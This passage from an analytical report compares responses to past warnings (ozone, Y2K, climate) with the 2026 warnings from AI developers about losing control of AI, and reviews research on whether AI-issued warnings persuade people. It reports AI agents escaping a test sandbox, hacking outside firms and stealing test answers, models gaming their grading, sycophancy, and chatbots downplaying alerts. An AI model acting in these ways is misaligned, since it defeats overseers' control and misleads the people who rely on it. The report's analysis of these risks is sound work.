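Because the rules were otherwise the same, the experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold can stop people from cooperating even when they all believe in the danger. They are much weaker evidence about why governments failed to cut emissions, for several reasons:

- **Who suffers.** The players lost their own money within the hour. Governments mostly impose costs on today's voters to protect people who will live later, so the games may make cooperation look too easy.
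- **Who decides.** A student doesn't have to answer to an oil company or an electorate. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, moved a little closer to real negotiations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. The strategies that came to dominate involved giving less than a fair share and leaving others to make up the difference.
- **How long they have.** Barrett and Dannenberg's students made one final decision, while governments meet every year and can respond to each other. With ten rounds, the groups in Hurlstone's study did far better under uncertainty than Barrett and Dannenberg's had done.
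- **What they can change.** Players had to accept the rules, but governments can write new ones. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of coordination, because each country then wants to join as long as enough others do.

The Paris Agreement relies on countries to set their own pledges and review each other's progress. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett and a colleague later tested a similar "name-and-shame" design. Players agreed on higher targets and made larger pledges, but contributed barely more than they would have without it. Real countries have also pledged less than their shared goal requires, as players did when the threshold was uncertain. Lobbying and short time horizons could also explain that shortfall, so the similarity doesn't show that uncertainty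 caused it.

### The six cases compared

| | Climate change | 2008 financial crisis | Antibiotic resistance | Pandemics | Ozone depletion | Y2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainty of date or threshold** | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Exact date |
| **Speed of harm** | Slow | Sudden, after a slow build-up | Slow | Sudden | Slow | Sudden |
| **Who pays** | Fuel producers and users | Lenders and borrowers | Patients, farmers, drug companies, taxpayers | Taxpayers, every year | A few chemical companies and their customers | Owners of the computers, who also benefit |
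| **Substitute or repair** | Expensive at first, now often cheap | Safer lending, at lower profit | Few new drugs | Masks, staff and laboratories | Available within a few years | Corrected software |
| **Actors needed** | Most large economies | A few regulators | Nearly every country | Each country for its own supplies | A few producing countries at first | Each owner separately |
| **Acceptance** | High among most governments | Low | High | High for flu, low for coronaviruses | High by 1987 | High by the late 1990s |
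| **Outcome** | Partly prevented | Not prevented | Mostly not prevented | Not prevented | Mostly prevented | Few failures; the value of the repairs is disputed |

Societies acted in time on ozone depletion and Y2K. In both cases, a workable substitute or repair was available or close, and some of those who had to pay could gain by acting before everyone else did. Climate change partly fits this pattern, since growth in emissions slowed as solar and wind power became cheap. Acceptance of the warnings was high for ozone and Y2K, but it was also high for climate change and antibiotic resistance, so acceptance alone can't be enough. A known deadline isn't necessary, because the ozone negotiators had none. The speed of the harm also makes no obvious difference, since ozone depletion was slow and the Y2K failures would have been sudden.

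Pandemic preparedness doesn't fit the pattern. Masks were available, and a country that stored enough of them would have protected its own people whatever its neighbours did. Countries may have failed to do this because a stockpile costs money every year, whereas a company has to replace a chemical or repair a program only once. But such an explanation is easy to think of after the fact and would need testing on other cases. We can learn little from the 2008 crisis about who is willing to pay, because most of the officials who could have acted didn't believe the warnings.

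Six cases can't establish what causes timely action, especially when people chose them for their fame and already knew the outcomes. If a feature unrelated to success is present in two of the six cases, it has a 1 in 15 chance of being present in exactly the two successes. With six such features, the chance that at least one matches the successes perfectly is about a third. The real features are also linked. A cheap substitute weakens the opposition and makes it easier to act alone, so even a much larger set of cases might not be enough to tell which of the three matters most.

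## The 2026 warnings from AI developers and the response to them

In 2026, several of the people building the most powerful AI systems warned that humans could lose control of them, and companies and governments began to respond. Unlike the outcomes of the warnings about ozone and Y2K, the outcome of these warnings is still unknown. This provides a rare chance to study whether and how warnings lead to sufficient action before hindsight can distort the account.

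The people giving these warnings are also unusually able to act on them. Fleming could only advise doctors and patients, but the head of an AI company can stop training a model. In that respect, AI developers resemble Countrywide's executives, who kept making loans they believed were dangerous.

### The warnings from June to November

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. In it, staff members Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expressed concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Favaro and Clark said that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable. But they warned that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend (misalignment),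 and that such faults could grow as models built new models, "until we lose control of them".

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, a weaker request than Fortune (2026) described when it reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". They promised research on how developers could check that others had stopped. If such checks existed, they expected Anthropic to join a pause that its main rivals also joined. They thought that one company pausing alone would change which company was ahead but accomplish much less.

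According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, where the agents stole the answers to the test they were taking. A week later, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) gives the number of signers as 1,324. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

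The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

In September, some employees used much stronger language. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more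 capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that concern was greater among more senior employees.

A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he stressed that this did not mean halting. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

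In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His main worry, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026), is that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Three companies made further appeals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside audits and let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis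 of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

These proposals would bind companies to very different degrees. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's proposal is much closer to something Congress could pass, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

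### What companies and governments did

The table sorts the main responses into declarations, plans, commitments (backed by money, law or an enforceable duty) and results. A result is a change companies have already made to how they build or release AI, whether or not it made anyone safer.

| Response | Who | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in some training, August and September | OpenAI | Result, now over |
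| Safety review before a model moves closer to release | OpenAI | Plan in use, which OpenAI can change |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic | Result |
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Result, still under way |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Plan |
| State AI safety laws | State legislatures | Commitment |
| June order restricting two Anthropic models | US Commerce Department | Commitment and result, lifted in July |
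| Government testing before release | US government | Plan, voluntary |
| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Declaration |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Two members of Congress | Plan |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Declaration |
| Call for a global framework within a year | UN Secretary-General | Declaration |

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. An earlier two-week pause, which Axios reported on 18 August, covered only some of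 its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

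The US government's most forceful action came in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The company had to suspend the models entirely for several weeks. The order shows that the government can stop a powerful model quickly. But officials cited undefined national security concerns, so it is weak evidence that they accepted the warning about losing control of AI.

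In June, President Trump also issued an executive order calling for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this testing as voluntary on paper, though officials used other powers to delay releases. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, which makes the framework hard for outsiders to judge.

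The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

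Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in September, but Congress has not passed it (Reason, 2026). The signers of the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, 2026).

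The state laws are real commitments, though California passed its law in 2025, before any of these warnings. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three strongest laws called the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot". They thought only coordinated efforts to slow development were likely to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they didn't expect their own laws to be enough.

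OpenAI may also have made future warnings less likely. After the July statement it dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to its oversight committees that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny being the source of a leak to a news site. They are hardly neutral about their own dismissal, but if they are right about the effect on colleagues, some warnings will never be issued.

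### Sincere alarm, marketing or a bid for favourable rules

About a quarter of Americans told pollsters in September that AI leaders were issuing warnings to market their products. An executive who warns that a product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it is very powerful, and the timing of Anthropic's warnings gives some reason for suspicion. Days before the June text, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Its shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take".

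But rapid progress in AI could also explain the timing, since it would make developers more worried and their companies more valuable at the same time. Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was unlikely to help the company sell its products. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic.

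David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they cost $20 million a year, the expense would be minor for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would put one with $20 million out of business. Amodei's proposal is aimed at the most advanced models, which few small companies can afford to build, so the strength of this objection depends on which models Congress decides to cover.

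Amodei could be right about the danger even if Sacks is right about who would benefit. DuPont stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, but CFCs were still destroying ozone. A company's stake in a rule is poor evidence about the risk, though it is a good reason to have someone else write the details.

Accepting a disadvantage that rivals don't share is better evidence of a company's sincerity than its statements are. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's September pause both meet this standard, if only modestly. The June text, the July statement and the White House accord required the companies to give up little. The people behind them may still have been sincere, because someone who fully believes in the danger may refuse to slow down alone.

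### How fast and how large the response has been

OpenAI paused some training within three months of Anthropic's June text. Within six months, Anthropic had delayed a major model and six countries had signed the Paris Call. Measured from June, this was faster than the responses to two earlier warnings. Governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's ozone paper to agree on the Montreal Protocol, and the EU took 37 years after Swann's report to end the use of antibiotic growth promoters.

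However, the response looks better when measured from 2026 than from earlier warnings. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, and in 2023 campaigners published an open letter calling for a pause. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

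AI is also changing much faster than the ozone layer did. Favaro and Clark wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, models can now do tasks almost three times as long as they could in June. Congress passed no new law to slow AI down over the same period.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. His median estimates are very uncertain, and those for the two waiting periods assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

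| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It is much less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

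The response still looks small by the standard Amodei set in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two or three days is less than 1 percent of a year, and even the waiting period he wants Congress to impose would delay either of Lifland's milestones by less than half a year.

Lifland believes it would take many years to make the risk very small. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both are right, the United States could not slow down for that long and keep its lead unless it reached an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he fears that a pause would let authoritarian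 states build powerful AI first.

A longer delay could also do harm. If slowing down for a year reduced the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would save about 80 million people on average. But about 60 million people die every year, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Delaying those cures by a year could therefore lead to tens of millions of deaths. This comparison leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humans became extinct.

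### Why nobody can score these warnings yet

Nobody can yet say whether the warnings about losing control of AI are accurate, but some of the forecasts about capability are easier to check. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that tasks taking a skilled person days could come within reach this year. In November the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete some tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, more than three working days. That supports their view of how fast AI is improving, but a capable system could still remain under human control.

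The probabilities are much harder to test. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and ten years without it would be only weak evidence against a high estimate. Suppose an observer thinks the true chance of extinction within a decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. After ten years without extinction, the observer should still give the 10 percent figure a 48 percent chance of having been right.

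Amodei's warning about a botnet has the nearest date, between March and September 2027. But he said only that AI agents could be capable of such an attack, and if better safeguards prevent one, the preparedness paradox will make his warning hard to judge. Evaluators could learn more by measuring how often models attack systems without being asked to, and how much damage they could do. Tracking those results from one model to the next would provide evidence before the end of 2027, whether or not an attack takes place.

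## Whether a warning from an AI would carry more weight than one from human experts

People issued the main warnings of 2026 about losing control of AI, but AI systems could issue such warnings too. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week. An AI's warning could affect whether people believe in a danger, whether they act to address it and which policies they support. These effects don't always occur together, so evidence of one doesn't establish the others.

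### Whether people believe AI sources

The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people around the world about AI every other month. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more than chatbots. Chatbots were trusted by 55 percent of people, compared with about 34 percent for AI companies.

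CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the result as a belief that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, but people may believe this because they think badly of politicians. Each round had about 1,000 participants, and the year's sample averages about 90 people for each of 70 countries. CIP calls its samples representative but doesn't explain in either summary how it recruited people. Participants answered through an AI-enabled interface, so people who avoid AI may be missing. Many of the experts who issue warnings work at public research institutions, so the survey gives little reason to think that people would believe a chatbot over them.

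In most experiments that compare AI with human experts directly, people favour the experts slightly. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults health advice attributed to a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Average credibility on a five-point scale was 3.53 for the human nurse's advice, 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Advice that went against common sense lost about the same amount of credibility whoever gave it, and the loss was greater for advice about chest pain than for advice about diet. Any warning about an unfamiliar catastrophe could lose credibility in the same way. But participants who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent, so an AI might reach some people who reject official experts.

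Part of the experts' advantage comes from how they write. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 Americans the same financial facts and recommendations in different styles. Even without labels, participants rated the style of a professional planner above that of an AI on eight of ten measures. Developers could presumably teach an AI to write more like a planner.

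Labels have had mixed effects:

- **Health messages.** In an experiment with 1,500 people, Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found that saying at the start that AI had written a public health message made it less credible, and people retained 17 percent less of the information. Revealing it afterwards did substantial damage to trust in the source.
- **News.** Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for AI. Readers seemed more sceptical when a label implied that no human had overseen the work.
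- **Science posts.** Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested AI labels on 433 people. The Debrief reports that the labels made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. If the same happened with warnings, a label would do the most harm to the accurate ones.
- **Precise advice.** A comparison in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows people changing their estimates by similar amounts whether researchers had labelled the advice human or AI.

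Older research, from before chatbots could explain their advice, was also divided. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple formulas often predicted patients' behaviour at least as well as clinicians did, but many clinicians refused to use them. Researchers later called this reluctance algorithm aversion. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing it make mistakes. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters relied on such advice less, which is discouraging if a warning has to persuade expert officials.

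### Whether AI changes people's policy views

A source can change people's views without being especially trusted. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference.

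The AI label did about one point worse than the human label, though the true gap could be anywhere from a 2.9-point penalty to a 0.8-point advantage. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label. Gallegos and colleagues also deliberately chose policies that few people had strong views about. People may care more about the source when they are asked to accept a serious danger and an expensive response.

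AI can be more persuasive than human experts in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in text chats with British adults. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

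| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Speed explains much of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Human experts could reduce the gap by preparing longer material in advance, but they would still struggle to answer thousands of people at once.

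### Whether people act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the debating study's final experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

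How much a version of the AI changed people's views had almost no correlation with how many signatures it produced in either petition experiment, although with only 15 versions in one and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. The prompts provide better evidence. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change views but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan how to act and 23.7 for mixing all the methods. An honest AI could use facts and practical plans freely, so honesty alone need not make it much less effective.

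The conversations with the AI changed views mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. The effect on existing supporters matters here because people already believe accepted warnings. However, signing a petition takes a few minutes and costs no money. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, whereas people outside the study could close the chat if they were tired of the subject.

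Human experts' predictions influenced people more than an AI's in one experiment. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which people can give up a guaranteed reward in the hope that a predictor foresaw this and left them a larger one. Participants gave up the guaranteed reward in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one and 36.6 percent when human experts had. Making this choice is very different from responding to a warning, but the results suggest that many people take a human expert's foresight more seriously than an AI's.

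### Hazard warnings and warnings about AI

Two studies in China address this question more directly. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* tested 599 residents and found that they trusted government warnings more than AI ones. Matching warnings from both raised people's trust and their intention to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. An AI warning could therefore lead people to take precautions even if they trusted the government more.

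Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, surveyed 619 people and found that warnings from AI and from experts both increased preparation for disasters. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which they attribute to information fatigue, but using both sources may still work better than using one.

These studies concern familiar dangers such as storms and floods, which most people know how to prepare for. At least one experiment has tested warnings about AI itself. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes showing 635 Chinese adults a social media post about an AI risk, attributed to an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. The published description gives no results, and its listed measures include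 credibility and fear but not action.

Human speakers can change minds about extinction risk from AI. At a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience was probably more interested in the subject than most people are. Nobody knows whether an AI giving the same talk would have been more or less persuasive.

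### Why an AI's warning might carry more weight

An AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people can check. It could answer thousands of questions a year, while a human expert might need decades to build a comparable record. In 2024 the ForecastBench project found that the best language models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

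Trust may take longer to develop than accuracy. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of more than 6,000 British adults, in which about 80 percent were confident making decisions based on forecasts from conventional physics-based models, compared with about 40 percent for AI forecasts. In the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, Edward Pope, who led the research, calls this "rational scepticism" because people have decades of experience with conventional forecasts and almost none with AI ones. A good record on weather or elections would also be only indirect evidence of how well an AI could predict a loss of human control. Such a loss has never happened, so human experts have no direct record of predicting it either.

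Constant availability is a more certain advantage. An AI can answer a minister's objections at any hour, explain the same danger to a farmer in different terms, and cheaply draft the kind of ready-to-use options that Meyer found in the best warnings.

People may also believe an AI because it seems to be speaking against its own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. An AI that asks people to limit AI might benefit in the same way. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less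 intent on persuading them.

The comparison with the criminal is imperfect, because it is unclear whether an AI has interests or would lose anything by warning people. A listener should consider how much more likely the AI is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose the listener starts with a 10 percent estimate, and the AI would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A warning should then raise the estimate to 31 percent. If the AI's training makes it warn 60 percent of the time when there is no danger, the estimate should rise only to 13 percent.

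### Why it might carry less

People's belief that an AI has no agenda is easy to weaken. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short notice that AI can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can instruct it to persuade. The notice cut the AI's influence by about half. Gallegos's labels had no such effect, which suggests that suspecting a motive weakens persuasion more than knowing that an AI wrote the message. A company that opposed an AI's warning could easily raise this suspicion, for example by pointing out that the AI's maker profits from making its products sound powerful. However, the study tested contested political questions, and the notice might have less effect on a warning with strong factual evidence.

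Developers also train models partly on what users like, which can make them flatter people. In CIP's surveys, 44.5 percent felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and only 4.8 percent felt less certain. Some of the more certain users may have learned something, but flattery would produce the same pattern. A model that flatters might warn worried users and reassure confident ones. Telling people about the problem may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering AI, and labels that described the flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but did little to reduce its influence.

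An AI can also fail to pass on an existing warning. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compared chatbots' answers with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. In one version of the test, seven of 69 answers downplayed an active alert and 19 discussed a different hazard.

Rival models may disagree, which would weaken the warning even if most of them gave it. In the example above, three independent models that all warned would raise the estimate from 10 to 88 percent. If two warned and one gave reassurance, the estimate would be back at 31 percent. If companies have trained their models on similar text, the models could all make the same mistake, so their agreement should raise the estimate much less.

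An AI's constant availability can also weaken its warnings, because people easily ignore a warning they see every day. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) describes how repeated emergency messages lead people to stop reading them. False alarms can also make people stop listening to a source, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, but the damage from one apparent false alarm may be limited. After a 2025 earthquake in Turkey, researchers surveyed people who had received an automatic alert on their Android phones. Among those who felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust the alerts less, while 1,022 said their trust was unaffected, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026).

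Perhaps an AI's most serious weakness is its lack of standing in institutions. A chief medical officer can commission an exercise, put advice in writing and later tell an inquiry that ministers ignored it. An official who ignores a chatbot usually has nothing to explain. Acting on its advice can be riskier, because the official may be blamed if it is wrong. In a pilot described in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), municipal staff asked who would be responsible for a bad recommendation. Their trust rose when the system recorded the time, model version and data behind each recommendation. Such records help people check the advice, but someone still has to take responsibility for it.

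An AI warning can gain some credibility from the institution that issues it. If a weather service checks an AI forecast and issues it under its own name, the public gets a warning from a source it already trusts. The service's experts would be accountable for the warning, so the AI would be helping them rather than competing with them.

### The links an AI could strengthen

An AI can help most by getting a warning heard and believed. It can reach many people at once, answer each person's doubts and keep warning them for longer than any expert could. Most officials rejected the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI with access to banks' records might have traced which banks held the risky mortgages and given officials the evidence they lacked.

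The evidence that AI could raise a danger's priority is weaker but still encouraging, because the petition experiments influenced people who already agreed. If even a small share of the voters who expect a catastrophe chose candidates on that basis because an AI persuaded them to, politicians might notice. But opponents could use equally persuasive AI to defend the status quo, and companies with a lot to lose could afford to use more of it.

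None of these experiments tested whether an AI could get a government to pass a budget or a law, or to act on a large enough scale. Governments already believed the warnings about antibiotic resistance, and a more convincing messenger would not have changed who had to pay.

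## The argument that honest AI warnings would prevent a loss of human control

Antibiotic resistance mostly harms people other than those who would have to pay to prevent it. A loss of human control might be different, because presidents and chief executives could lose their power along with everyone else. Some people therefore expect leaders to try to prevent it out of self-interest once they receive honest warnings from AI.

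Much of the debate took place in online discussions of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues that argues humans could lose influence step by step. One optimistic commenter expected people to ask AI advisers where different ways of running a company or government would lead, and to reject any that led to total human disempowerment. The commenter assumed that each adviser would be wise and loyal to the person it served, and conceded that problems requiring coordination might be harder.

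Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar case about the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies. He thought that with truthful AI they would know they were about to lose power, and that it would be easy for so few people to agree to prevent it. He called his notes very rough, and they contain some of the best objections to his view.

### The argument in six premises

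1. AI can foresee that humans are losing control, early enough for a warning to be useful.
2. It says so honestly, and people have access to AI that does.
3. The people with power hear the warning and believe it.
4. They care more about preventing the loss than about what they gain by carrying on.
5. They can still act in time.
6. Their action lasts.

If all six are true, humans keep control. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all six are true would be 53 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 26 percent.

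However, AI could repeat a warning that failed. If five attempts were independent and each had a 26 percent chance of success, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But the attempts would hardly be independent, because a government that ignores a warning for competitive reasons one year will usually have the same reasons the next. People might also keep control without AI warnings, so losing it would not be inevitable even if the premise were false.

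### Whether AI would foresee the loss and say so

Scientists predicted climate change and antibiotic resistance well, so slow harms can be foreseen. But they could check their forecasts with thermometers and laboratory tests, and there is no agreed measure of human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. Suppose a city council approves a budget that an AI wrote and no councillor understands. The council has arguably lost control of its spending, but voters can still replace it. A useful warning would therefore have to specify who was losing control and of what.

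AI may also be bad at forecasting slow social change. Companies train it for profitable tasks, and some participants in the discussion thought it could stay weak at these forecasts, which are hard to learn from the available data. The usual reply is that if an AI as capable as people can't foresee the problem, people can't either. But a warning can be useful without being very precise. Charney's panel gave a wide range for future warming, and governments still signed a climate treaty.

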